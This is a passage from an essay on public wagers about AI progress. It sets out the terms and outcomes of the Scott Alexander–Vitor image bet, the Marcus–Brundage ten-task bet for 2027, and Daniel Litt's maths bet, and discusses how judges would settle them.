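A fall in investment would be hard to interpret too. Burry and colleagues debated whether the spending was a historic misallocation of capital. It could be one even if scaling works, because competition might eliminate profits. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one party gives a crash about a 25% chance and the other about 4%, although both expect slower progress than *AI 2027* describes. One of their criteria for a crash is whether Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion by the end of 2026. That measures demand for chips, which can collapse for reasons unrelated to what a larger model could do.

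### Wagers

A wager makes both sides write down what would count as losing. In February 2026, deBoer offered one in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* because he thought nobody took scepticism seriously otherwise. He says he will believe claims about AI only when someone can show him the effects now. Public predictions without such terms are easy to grade unfairly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five settled forecasts. The misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

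In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a $100 bet about scale with a reader called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by giving one character's hat to another. Alexander thought larger models would fix this, while Vitor thought the errors came from the lack of an internal model of the world. The bet covered five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for at least three of the prompts.

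Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won the bet, using images from Google's Imagen. Imagen could not be used to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Many readers thought some details were still wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff assess the images, and the staff agreed with the readers. Alexander agreed to wait. In 2025, Chen ruled that Alexander had won with the image generator in GPT-4o.

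The fixed terms of the bet stopped a supporter from counting a near miss as a success, then stopped the sceptical side from demanding more once the model passed. Alexander predicted the outcome correctly, but that does not settle whether scale made the difference, because the method also changed. DALL-E 2 made pictures by gradually removing noise, while GPT-4o's generator builds them piece by piece inside a language model.

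Marcus has offered several wagers. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecasts, and a later offer, which Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, concerned the prediction for 2025 that Musk went on to miss. The bet that somebody accepted is with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

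| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Understanding stories | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel beyond its literal text |
| Games | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Factual writing | Write engaging obituaries without inventions; write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases |
| Code | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines without bugs from a plain description |
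| Work at the highest level | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries |
| Mathematics | Turn proofs from the literature into a form that a program can check |

The tasks leave out physical work, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general capability. It is less clear that fewer than eight would be strong evidence against it. A reader commented at the time that very few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, so a system could fail several tasks and still match an ordinary person. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at every other task, including the Nobel-calibre discovery.

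Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, a bet that favours him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. The odds are much weaker evidence of Marcus's beliefs, since the bet favours him if he puts Brundage's chance anywhere below 91%, and the two asked readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from them. They also pledged to give their sums to charity whoever wins, so the result mainly decides which charities benefit. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

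With a year to go, some of the tasks look much closer than they did then. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, and the leading models can learn small unfamiliar games without instructions. Neither result quite meets the terms. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage clarified that a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only theorems already in the formal libraries or traceable to them with limited extra reading. The game task covers almost any new video game, and Erdil expects something close to that only in 2027.

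In March 2025, Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1 that AI would not be able to write papers as good as the year's best by 2030. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had already conceded. Litt had made himself the judge of the papers' quality, so he could have put off conceding for years.

Marcus and Brundage will need a panel of judges to decide their bet. Both must accept the judges, who have broad discretion to consult anyone and take months to decide. A task can count even if no company has attempted it, provided it would be feasible with about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort, so the judges have to estimate what a system could do as well as observe what it does. The discovery task may be the hardest to settle, because it requires "little or no human involvement". Marcus has already argued that Alpöge's guidance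 was essential to the Riemann proof. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the judges would have to decide how much help the model had and whether a proof in pure mathematics counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.
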